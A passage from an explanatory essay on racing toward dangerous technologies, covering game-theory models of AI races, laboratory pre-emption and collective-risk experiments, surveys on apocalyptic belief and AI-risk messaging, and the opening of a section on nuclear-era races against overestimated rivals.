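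*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states learn about a technology step by step, so the laggard may catch up over time. In each period, each state can wait, use a modest version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. In this model, a close race is safer than an uneven one if enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance of winning by gambling. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger grows when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners, who give up when they are far behind but cut corners when they are slightly behind because they know they can't win otherwise.

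Safer technology can also make disaster more likely. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent per attempt. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard holds back, and above 20 per cent both states are more cautious. Safety research that lowers the risk from just over 20 per cent to just under 17 can raise the chance that the race ends in disaster, because it reduces the fear that was restraining both states. Lowering the risk further does make disaster less likely, since both states are already using their most powerful version.

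The same model includes a clear case of fear of a disaster adding to the danger. A leader that expects a frustrated laggard to act recklessly may itself use a riskier version of the technology, to end the race before the laggard can cause a disaster. The leader is willing to take this extra risk because the laggard's accident would kill the leader's people too, so the motive disappears in a variant where an accident harms only the state responsible for it.

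*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a model to interpret a game that volunteers played online. Players in the model tend to copy whichever strategy has done best. Unsafe work advances a player one and a half steps per round and safe work advances it one, but a player who always works unsafely has up to a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything after winning. When strong competition between strategies leaves little room for chance, players who always work unsafely do best at 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the best strategy is to begin unsafely and then copy the rival's last move, so two players who both use it always work unsafely. Only at 90 per cent is it best to begin safely and then copy. The loss affects only the player who suffers it, so these results apply more to ordinary business or military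 risks than to extinction.

### Katja Grace's payoffs

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, doubts that developers of advanced AI are in an arms race at all. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, starts with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Grace then supposes that building anything destroys everyone, at a cost of 10 to each, and finally that it does so half the time. One player's average payoffs are:

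| | No risk of doom | 50% risk of doom | Certain doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In the first column, building is better whatever the rival does. The middle column is a stag hunt, in which building is better only if the rival builds too. In the last column, building is always worse, so a rival's programme is no reason to start one. With Grace's figures, the arms race becomes a stag hunt when the risk of doom passes 45 per cent, and building is always worse above 90 per cent.

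The 45 per cent comes from made-up payoffs, and other payoffs give very different thresholds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, gives a general rule for a similar game. If the gain from winning is *W* and the loss from doom is *D*, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of doom reaches *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad.

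This rule doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because it concerns whether a player would build if the rival had certainly stopped, when the player couldn't lose to it. But fear of losing matters a great deal when the rival's intentions are uncertain. In Grace's middle column, a player should hold back if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the rival will. If the harm from losing to a rival whose AI works were 100 instead of 10, the player would have to be 98 per cent sure.

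The value of winning is also open to dispute. One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that superintelligence could let an individual live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who expects that might accept a much higher risk than the public would. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace similarly argues that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a lot.

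Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which one player's safety work partly protects the other. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed and is more likely to waste a victory. The player still does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning. Half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe one for the player.

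Spillovers of this kind can also change which choice is safer in the earlier example. Against a careless rival with a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster, rushing gives a total risk of 38 per cent and being careful gives 40 per cent. If the careful developer's published research cut the rival's risk to 50 per cent, being careful would give a total risk of 30 per cent. This depends on the rival using the research, and Grace concedes that it might not.

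*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI companies to cities dragging wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The companies are certainly racing, but they may be making a mistake, so their hurry doesn't refute Grace.

### Many rivals, reckless rivals and tyrants

Grace's tables have only two players, but a developer with many competitors has less reason to hold back. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. As the industry splits into more firms, it puts more of its resources into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each firm expects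 that achieving AGI would do that firm more harm than good.

In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is consistent with the final column of Grace's table, where doom is certain and nobody can hope to win. It also means that executives can sincerely warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology. In the same model, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly gives its competitors reason to slow down too.

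*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further by modelling a catastrophe that would hit both sides equally. Investors normally delay a risky project that they can't undo, but here the catastrophe drops out of each side's comparison between moving first and moving second, leaving only the fear that the rival will move first. This holds only if the catastrophe is about equally likely whoever goes first and however carefully they work. In the worked example, a developer's own choice moved the total risk from 10 to 26 per cent, so fear of the technology still gave it a reason to be careful. Higher risk also discourages racing in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026): two firms can race indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high.

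Another objection is that the rival may in fact be worse. Whether it is reckless is partly a matter of fact, and the 63 and 43 per cent thresholds show how reckless it would have to be. Whether it is tyrannical depends more on values. *Against racing to AGI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". A reader of Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected that the loser is at the winner's mercy even if the AI works perfectly. Grace suspects that almost any humans advised by a superintelligence would eventually create a similarly good world, but admits that a foolish winner might make its mistakes permanent first.

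In the worked example, someone who thinks a rival's rule would be as bad as extinction is right, by their own values, to rush even against a careful rival. Rushing raises the risk of disaster from 10 to 26 per cent for everyone, including people in other countries who would have preferred either winner to a disaster.

People who fear tyranny could still prefer an agreement that stops both sides. Aschenbrenner, as quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". *Against racing to AGI* argues that cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of racing with much less risk. If the race is a stag hunt, neither side would want to cheat on a treaty it trusted the other to keep, so the main difficulty would be checking that both sides comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would want to cheat even if it was sure the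 other was complying, so the treaty would need penalties as well as inspectors.

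## Laboratory games about fear, races and shared disaster

Schelling's calculating players hold back unless they think an attack is fairly likely. To see whether real people do the same, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, gave pairs of strangers 1,500 yen each and 60 seconds in which either could press a button. If neither did, both kept all their money. The first to press paid 100 yen, which made the other player lose 1,000 yen and disabled that player's button. Pressing could not make anyone richer, so the only reasons to attack were spite and fear of being attacked first.

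In some pairs only one player had a button, so that player had no reason to fear an attack. Only 1 of 26 such players attacked, compared with half of the 32 whose partner also had a button. In a second experiment, both players in every pair had a button, and about 30 per cent of the 132 players attacked.

In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Players now began with 1,000 yen and lost 500 if their partner attacked. Only 19 per cent attacked. Afterwards, attackers reported having worried more than other players did that their partner would be faster. Only 5 of the 34 attackers said they would be happier with a successful attack than with both players keeping everything.

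Fear may not explain every attack. Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, ran a version of the game with 140 Chinese students, and 32 per cent attacked a partner who had no button, against 57 per cent when both had one. The instructions may have misled some of them by telling players to protect their capital and describing the button as a way to stop the other player from causing losses. Liu and colleagues then added a milder button, which cost both players a little and prevented any attack. Among players whose partners could attack, 46 per cent chose the milder button and only 13 per cent still attacked, so most of those who wanted protection chose the less harmful way to get it.

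### Expecting an attack and feeling afraid

Nir Halevy, who studies organisations at Stanford University, tested whether feeling afraid makes people attack. Players recalled an experience that had made them feel a particular emotion, then played a similar game for $3. *The Value of Hope* (Chipman, 2017) reports that 49 per cent of the frightened players attacked, compared with 50 per cent of the control group and 31 per cent of the hopeful players. In other experiments, however, players did attack more often when Halevy raised the risk of being attacked.

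Players' choices thus seem to depend on what they expect the partner to do, and a frightened mood from an unrelated source adds little. Liu and colleagues found that more fearful players attacked more. But they measured fear by asking players whether they worried that the partner would press the button, which measures expectation as much as emotion, and they asked after the players had made their choice.

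Attacking can be a sensible response to such an expectation. Suppose that when both players press, each has an even chance of being first, and let *q* be the probability that the partner attacks. With the 2013 payoffs, waiting is worth 1,500 − 1,000*q* yen on average and attacking is worth 1,400 − 450*q*. Attacking is therefore better if *q* is above about 18 per cent. The same calculation gives a threshold for the other versions:

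| Experiment | Payoff if nobody attacks / for attacking first / for being attacked | Attacking pays if *q* is above | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first experiment | 1,500 / 1,400 / 500 yen | 18% | 50% |
| Simunovic and colleagues, second experiment | 1,500 / 1,400 / 500 yen | 18% | 30% |
| Halevy's control group, in Chipman | $3 / $2.50 / $0.50 | 33% | 50% |
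| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 / 900 / 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the first three rows, the attackers were right to be afraid because enough other players shared their fear. In the first experiment of 2013, half the players attacked, and attacking earned 1,175 yen on average while waiting earned 1,000. Everyone would have earned 1,500 yen if nobody had attacked. In the last row, too few players shared the fear, so the attackers were mistaken. They could expect about 861 yen, while those who waited could expect about 904.

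Governments usually decide in groups. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had 399 students play alone or in groups of three, with five minutes to think or talk. About 40 per cent of individuals attacked other individuals, and groups attacked other groups at almost the same rate, so discussion did not make people more or less likely to attack. But groups facing a single person attacked about twice as often. Mifune and colleagues had expected people to attack most when they faced a group. They suggest that the groups may have thought a lone opponent would be frightened enough to strike, which is how Schelling's householder reasons about the burglar, but they did not test this.

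Political rivalry also affects how readily people attack. *War or Peace?* (2017) describes games between 320 students in the United States, China and Japan who knew nothing about each other except nationality. The Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their compatriots, and students who saw relations between two countries as competitive attacked more. In a second experiment, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews that presented economic ties with China favourably or unfavourably. The favourable version reduced attacks on Chinese partners and the unfavourable one increased them. News about a rival can change how readily people strike first, at least for a few minutes and when only a few dollars are at stake. The interviews didn't warn of a catastrophe, so the experiment can't show what such a warning would do.

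### Weapons that both sides can see

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, studied the problem over many rounds. In their first-strike game, two players build up earnings, and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses everything earned so far and most of what is still to come, and can't strike back. Up to 80 per cent of players struck. Abbink and de Haan found that players strongly feared nastiness from each other, but they found no pure nastiness. Hostility was much lower where players came to trust each other.

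In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons to the game. Their 228 students in Australia earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 a round. For 12 rounds, they could spend AU$1 of that round's earnings on a "token" that worked like a missile. A strike cost AU$1.50 and ruined the player with fewer missiles, or both players if they had the same number. Players who cared only about money, and expected the same of their partners, would never have armed or struck.

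| Condition | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's missiles | 29 | 13 (45%) |
| Missiles are hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| One player starts half a missile ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| One player starts ahead, but the two can trade | 26 | 7 (27%) |

When players could see each other's missiles, nobody struck while the numbers were equal. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a missile in every round, at a total cost of AU$12 each, and never struck. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead, and in 13 of those somebody used the advantage to strike, usually at once. The last two columns of the arming table show a similar contrast.

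Players' spending hardly changed when the missiles were hidden, which suggests they were no less frightened. But a player who couldn't count the other's missiles couldn't tell whether a strike would be suicidal, and almost nobody risked it. Trade also helped, because the partners could agree to share AU$7 a round for as long as neither had struck, so a strike meant losing future income.

A player may also fear that a partner will grow stronger, which is the motive for preventive war. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) isolated this motive by letting only the declining player start a war. The players divide one prize now and another later. In each stage the rising player makes an offer, and the declining player accepts it or fights for both prizes together.

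Suppose each prize is worth 1, the declining player would win an early war 80 per cent of the time, and fighting costs 0.2. An early war is then worth 1.4 to the declining player. The rising player can hand over at most 1 now and can't be trusted to hand over anything later, so in theory war is certain. If fighting costs 0.7, war is worth only 0.9 and a generous first offer can prevent it. In the laboratory, binding promises, conversation and repeated meetings all made war less common, though binding promises helped much less than theory predicts. Very high fighting costs almost eliminated war when the rising player's first offer was large enough.

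### The AI race game

Fernández Domingos and Han ran their online AI race between June 2024 and July 2025 with participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They analysed the choices of 338 people. Each played a company competing with one other company, but did not develop anything. After at least five rounds, the player who was further ahead won a prize worth £2. Unsafe work was faster and paid more immediately. A winner's chance of losing everything was the share of rounds they had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

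Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe work. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose unsafe work about 56 per cent of the time at both levels.

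They added the 10 per cent version later, and the figure in that version was 64 per cent. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for sex, age, nationality and appetite for risk. Recruitment may partly explain the difference, since 69 per cent of the players in the 10 per cent version came from South Africa, against 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version.

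The size of the prize may explain why the maximum mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always work safely tie and earn £1.18 each. If one of them works unsafely in a single round, that player wins outright and earns more on average at every level of danger in the experiment. Even with the 90 per cent maximum, the unsafe round carries only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so the player's average earnings rise to about £1.99.

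After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to work unsafely right after their rival did. In the fullest regression, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move. In the type of regression they had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

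*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has even weaker evidence for the effect named in its title. In the simplest regression that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to work unsafely. That may be only because working unsafely is how players get ahead. The expected effect appears when the regression accounts for what both players did in the previous round, and then mainly where both had worked safely. It is just significant in one version (*p* = 0.048) and not in another (*p* = 0.113). Where both had worked unsafely, the estimates point the other way. Because the result varies with the version of the regression and was found after the planned tests had failed, it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

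A setback hurt only the winner, so even a firm result would not show how people respond to the danger of a shared catastrophe.

### Disasters that strike the whole group

Climate change researchers have designed games in which everyone can lose together. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, all six kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they all faced the same chance of losing everything, which was 90 per cent for some groups, 50 for others and 10 for the rest.

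A fair share of the target was €20, leaving each player with €20. If nobody in a group paid, each player would have kept €4 on average at the 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Reaching the target was therefore clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk. Five of the ten groups facing that risk reached it, compared with one in ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. A greater shared danger produced more cooperation, but half the groups still failed when missing the target meant a 90 per cent chance of losing the money they had kept.

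In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people cooperate to avoid a disaster when they don't know where the danger begins. Players in groups of ten exchanged non-binding proposals and pledges, then could contribute up to 200 chips in total. If they contributed too few, each player lost €15. When players knew that 150 chips would be enough, most groups avoided the disaster. They did about as well when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the number of chips required could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed and the groups almost always failed.

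The reason is how much one more chip reduces the risk of disaster. The more expensive chips cost €1 each, and every chip contributed gave five cents back to each of the ten players. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has contributed 149, a player can spend €1 to avoid losing €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the player who pays for the chip, and the five-cent return brings the player's gain to 20 cents. The group gains €2 in total. Each player does better by letting others pay, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

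With these payoffs, contributing becomes worthwhile for the individual once the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In a later experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found a sharp divide of this kind. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow, but almost never when it was wide. Moderately better knowledge of the threshold would therefore achieve little unless it narrowed the range past the dividing line.

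### From students to states and companies

Fear of a partner made people strike first in the pre-emption games, while fear of a shared loss made them cooperate in the climate games, at least when they knew how much they had to contribute to prevent it. Uncertainty made players safer when they couldn't see each other's missiles, because any strike might have been suicidal, but it led groups to disaster when they didn't know the threshold, because any one sacrifice would probably have been wasted. A warning that AI will become uncontrollable at some unknown level of ability resembles the second case, so every developer might believe it and still wait for the others to stop.

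The climate games offered no prize for finishing ahead of the rest, and the AI race game had no shared disaster. Models of technology races include both, but none of these experiments did, so they can't show whether fear of losing or fear of disaster would prevail in a race where the winner's carelessness could ruin the loser too.

Students playing for a few pounds are also in a very different position from a cabinet or a company board. Halevy thinks the findings about emotion apply better to everyday relationships than to governments and armed forces, whose procedures may override a passing mood. *War or Peace?* argues for a closer connection, because political leaders have the same psychology as other people and have to answer to a frightened public, and because a local commander who overreacts can start a conflict without them. Neither argument includes evidence from actual leaders.

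The laboratory games differ from real conflicts in ways that exaggerate the danger. Most players met once, as strangers, and couldn't talk, and the experiments on trust, trade and preventive war suggest that lasting relationships make people less likely to attack. In the simplest games the victim also couldn't retaliate, whereas a nuclear power usually can. The games understate the danger in other ways. For example, no player received intelligence that the partner was about to attack.

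The direction of an effect in these games is more likely to carry over to real conflicts than its size, particularly when the experimenters changed only one thing, for example by taking away one player's button. The percentages do not show how often a government would strike first. Even among Japanese students playing much the same game, the attack rate ranged from 19 to 50 per cent.

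## Surveys and experiments on people who expect catastrophe

The 2013 survey that Pinker cites as evidence of resignation covered 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports that 54 per cent of respondents put the chance of their way of life ending within a century at 50 per cent or more, and 24 per cent gave odds that high for human extinction.

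Everyone then rated six statements about how to respond to the future. Two expressed what Randle and Eckersley call nihilism, two fundamentalism and two activism, and people could agree with as many as they liked. These are the shares who agreed with the stronger statement of each pair:

| Statement | End of way of life: under 50% | 50% or more | Extinction: under 50% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
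| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and those we love | 42% | 52% | 44% | 60% |
| We face a final conflict between good and evil | 27% | 44% | 29% | 58% |
| We must transform our worldview and way of life | 77% | 79% | 78% | 77% |

Pinker's majority is the 52 per cent of worried respondents who agreed with the statement in the first row. But 42 per cent of the less worried also agreed with it, and 79 per cent of the worried wanted to transform their way of life. At least 31 per cent of the worried must have agreed with both statements, so people who want to look after their families haven't necessarily given up on the world.

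The bottom row is not good evidence that fear makes people constructive, though. People who expected extinction were no more likely than anyone else to agree that we need to transform our worldview, and nearly everyone can agree with that statement because it commits them to nothing in particular. Randle and Eckersley think many people want profound change whether or not they fear the worst.

The widest gap, in the middle row, is in belief in a final conflict between good and evil. People who thought extinction at least as likely as not were twice as likely to hold this belief, which is the closest of all the answers to hatred of an enemy. Their fear may not have caused it. Someone whose religion already teaches that a last battle is coming has a reason to expect the end of humanity, and Americans were both the most worried about extinction and the most likely to believe in the final conflict.

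Avery Goods, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, found somewhat better evidence for resignation in an April 2024 survey of 2,053 Americans. Goods asked how dark people thought America's future would be and whether the country could overcome its problems. The gloomiest third were up to 10 per cent less motivated to vote in that year's presidential election than the rest. Gloomier people also reported less campaigning, donating and talking to others about voting. These are correlations, and Goods did not check who voted. The questions also combine expecting trouble with thinking that nobody can stop it, so the lower motivation may come from hopelessness rather than from expecting trouble.

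### Who brings about the end, and when

Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, tried to separate these beliefs. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they surveyed 1,409 Americans who were Catholic, mainline Protestant, evangelical Protestant, Jewish, Muslim or nonreligious. They asked how soon the world would end, whether humans would cause it, whether God or another supernatural force would, how much control the respondent had over it, and whether it would be good or bad.

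Each person then answered questions about one randomly chosen kind of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The questions covered how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) quotes the paper's list of extreme actions: spending 10 per cent of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order".

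About a third of the sample thought the world would end in their lifetime. These people saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action, so expecting the end soon doesn't always make people stop caring about the future. People who thought a divine force would cause the end were less willing to support extreme action.

The evidence about people who blame humans is less clear. *Apocalypse now?*, a press release from Billet's university, UC Irvine, reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) treats these beliefs separately. It links support for extreme action to expecting the end soon, but links blaming humans only to seeing greater risk. Both sources therefore suggest that people who blame humans take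 the dangers more seriously, but the evidence that they want drastic measures is weaker.

Even for people who expect the end soon, support for "extreme action" is hard to interpret because it covers very different choices. It includes wanting to spend a tenth of national income on preventing pandemics, which would be a very expensive precaution, and wanting to overthrow the government, which could start a civil war. None of the three options involves building a weapon before a rival does or attacking first. The result therefore shows that people who expect the end tend to want drastic action, which could make a catastrophe less or more likely.

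People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also supported more extreme action, which puzzled Billet and colleagues. Perhaps some of these people see overthrowing the social order as part of the renewal they hope for, rather than as a way to prevent catastrophe. The pattern remained after accounting for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

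People also mean different things when they agree that the world will end. In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that some mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. Only some of these are existential catastrophes. Because Billet and colleagues chose their sample for its religious variety, the one-third figure is only a rough estimate for the whole country.

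Goods found that people who believed problems were beyond solving tended to be more apathetic, while Billet and colleagues found that expecting catastrophe went with support for drastic measures. Both could be right, because they measured different beliefs. Billet and colleagues asked separately how near people thought the catastrophe was and how much control they felt they had over it, and those who felt some personal control were more willing to accept dramatic interventions. Someone who thinks disaster is close but avoidable has a reason to act, unlike someone who thinks it is inevitable.

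### Saying and doing

Endorsing martial law in a questionnaire has no consequences for the respondent. In May 2012 the polling company Ipsos found that one person in seven around the world thought the end was near, and 8 per cent named that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar finished. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (University of Oxford, 2024), an essay by a philosopher, points out that few of these people seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans that they expected never to repay. The essay offers no data on their borrowing, but people would have noticed if even a tenth of them had acted on the belief.

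Most people who tell a pollster that the end is near therefore probably do very little about it. This makes the belief a poor predictor of whether any one person will become violent, though a few believers may take it literally.

These beliefs also may not cause the attitudes that go with them. *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* reports six studies in which people's general beliefs about the world predicted how threatening they found a pandemic and whether they intended to protect themselves. When the researchers experimentally tried to shift those general beliefs, however, the perceptions of threat and the intentions did not change. The manipulation may have been too brief to change a deep belief, but the same doubt about cause applies to Billet's survey.

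### Experiments that frighten people

Health researchers have deliberately frightened people for decades with messages about smoking, disease and accidents. A team that included the psychologist Dolores Albarracín combined experiments from 1962 to 2014, covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. The team found very few circumstances in which such messages fail and none in which they backfire, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). The average effect was modest, at about 0.3 of a standard deviation, and the messages were more effective when they also told people that the recommended precaution would work.

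This is the best evidence against the idea that fear simply paralyses people. But a health message usually recommends something the listener can do, such as getting vaccinated, and researchers count it as a success if people move towards doing it. Someone who hears that superintelligence may kill everyone is given no comparable action to take. The experiments also show that fear helps to persuade people whether or not the advice that comes with it is good. A speech that warned of an enemy's weapons and recommended building more would count as a success if it made listeners want more weapons.

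Terror management theory holds that people cope with knowing they will die by clinging to the values of their own culture. If so, reminding them of death should make them more hostile to outsiders. In 2006, Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues reported that Iranian students who had thought about their own death preferred a fellow student who supported suicide attacks on Americans, while those who had thought about another unpleasant subject preferred one who opposed the attacks. In a second experiment, thinking about death made conservative American students, but not liberal ones, more supportive of military force that could kill thousands of civilians.

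These experiments were small, and the theory's replication record is poor. In a well-known experiment from 1994, thinking about death made American students favour a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Many Labs 4, a collaboration between laboratories, repeated the experiment with more than 1,500 participants and found no such effect, whether or not the laboratories had used advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory replied that several laboratories had recruited too few people, and that the effect appeared in the larger ones that followed the advice. Many Labs 4 did not test support for violence, but the experiments on violence use the same kind of reminder of death, so its failure to find the effect is a reason to put little weight on them.

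This research is also hard to apply to existential catastrophe, because thinking about one's own death differs from thinking about a disaster that would kill the enemy too. Thinking about such a disaster might make people less keen on war.

### Warnings about extinction from AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested another of Pinker's worries, that exotic dangers distract people from more pressing ones. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants either to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, or to a control group that read nothing. Some participants read about AI as a threat to humanity, some about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and some about its benefits.

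The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Concern about AI's present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines thought those harms would matter somewhat less if they occurred (by 0.42 points out of ten), but the third and largest experiment did not reproduce this. Every group still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

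So a short warning about AI can make people a little more worried about extinction without making them less worried about other things. That counts against Pinker's idea of a fixed stock of anxiety, at least for harms from the same technology. The finding may not hold for climate change or nuclear war, or for people exposed to years of alarming news instead of one set of headlines. These results also concern what people believe about AI, not what they want done about it. Someone who has become more worried might want to stop everyone building it or might want their own country to build it first.

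### Adding China

An older experiment, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019 as part of a survey report, asked Americans about that choice. All participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read an official's argument for investing heavily to stay ahead. Others read that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. Everyone then said whether the United States should spend more on military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

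The call to stay ahead changed very little. GovAI estimates that the warning with the Musk quotation reduced agreement with more military spending by 27 per cent, so in this case fear of the war made people less willing to race. But the warning with the Hawking quotation also mentioned catastrophic war and had no clear effect, so the single positive result should be treated with caution. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of news of a race, because even the control group had read about one. Many people saw no conflict between the two policies, as 29 per cent of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military spending.

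More recent polls have asked Americans about competition in AI without asking what they would give up to lead. In a RAND survey, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial* (2025), 72 per cent of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about China leading at 6 or more. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND infers that the worry comes from attitudes to China, not from fear of AI. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead.

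People usually favour AI safety when pollsters make them choose. America's New Majority Project found in 2024 that 66 per cent of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 per cent preferred policies that allow it. Support for limits weakened when the question mentioned that they might let China take the lead, but rapid development remained a minority position. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters wanted stricter rules even if that might mean losing the lead. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative they were offered.

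Some of the polls' sponsors have a stake in the results, and the wording of a forced choice can strongly affect the answers. The polls also measure the opinions of the public, which doesn't decide how fast a laboratory or an army moves. Still, they make it hard to argue that most ordinary Americans who hear about both dangers want to race.

Fear of a rival can even lead people to want an agreement. When Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested arguments for regulation, some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Like the hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt, they were willing to cooperate if the other side would too.

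## Weapons programmes built against overestimated rivals

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what it could do. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt urging American work on an atomic bomb, because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom and might build a bomb for Hitler. In 1958 Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist who had written a school essay against nuclear weapons, went to work at RAND on the danger from a Soviet missile force that barely existed. Szilárd and Ellsberg both feared nuclear weapons, but they feared even more that a tyrant would be the only one to have them.

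*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes both episodes as mistaken races, meaning crash programmes begun against a rival who was far behind or not racing at all. Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, wrote the essay to warn AI researchers against repeating the mistake by supporting a hasty national AI project. He adds the "bomber gap" of the 1950s and the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s, and thinks the main result in every case was to speed up something dangerous. He relies mostly on a history by Richard Rhodes and a memoir by Ellsberg. The American estimates of Soviet strength are now largely declassified, and they support some parts of his account better than others.

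### The German bomb

Roosevelt approved the atomic programme in October 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter to him and only once British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP.

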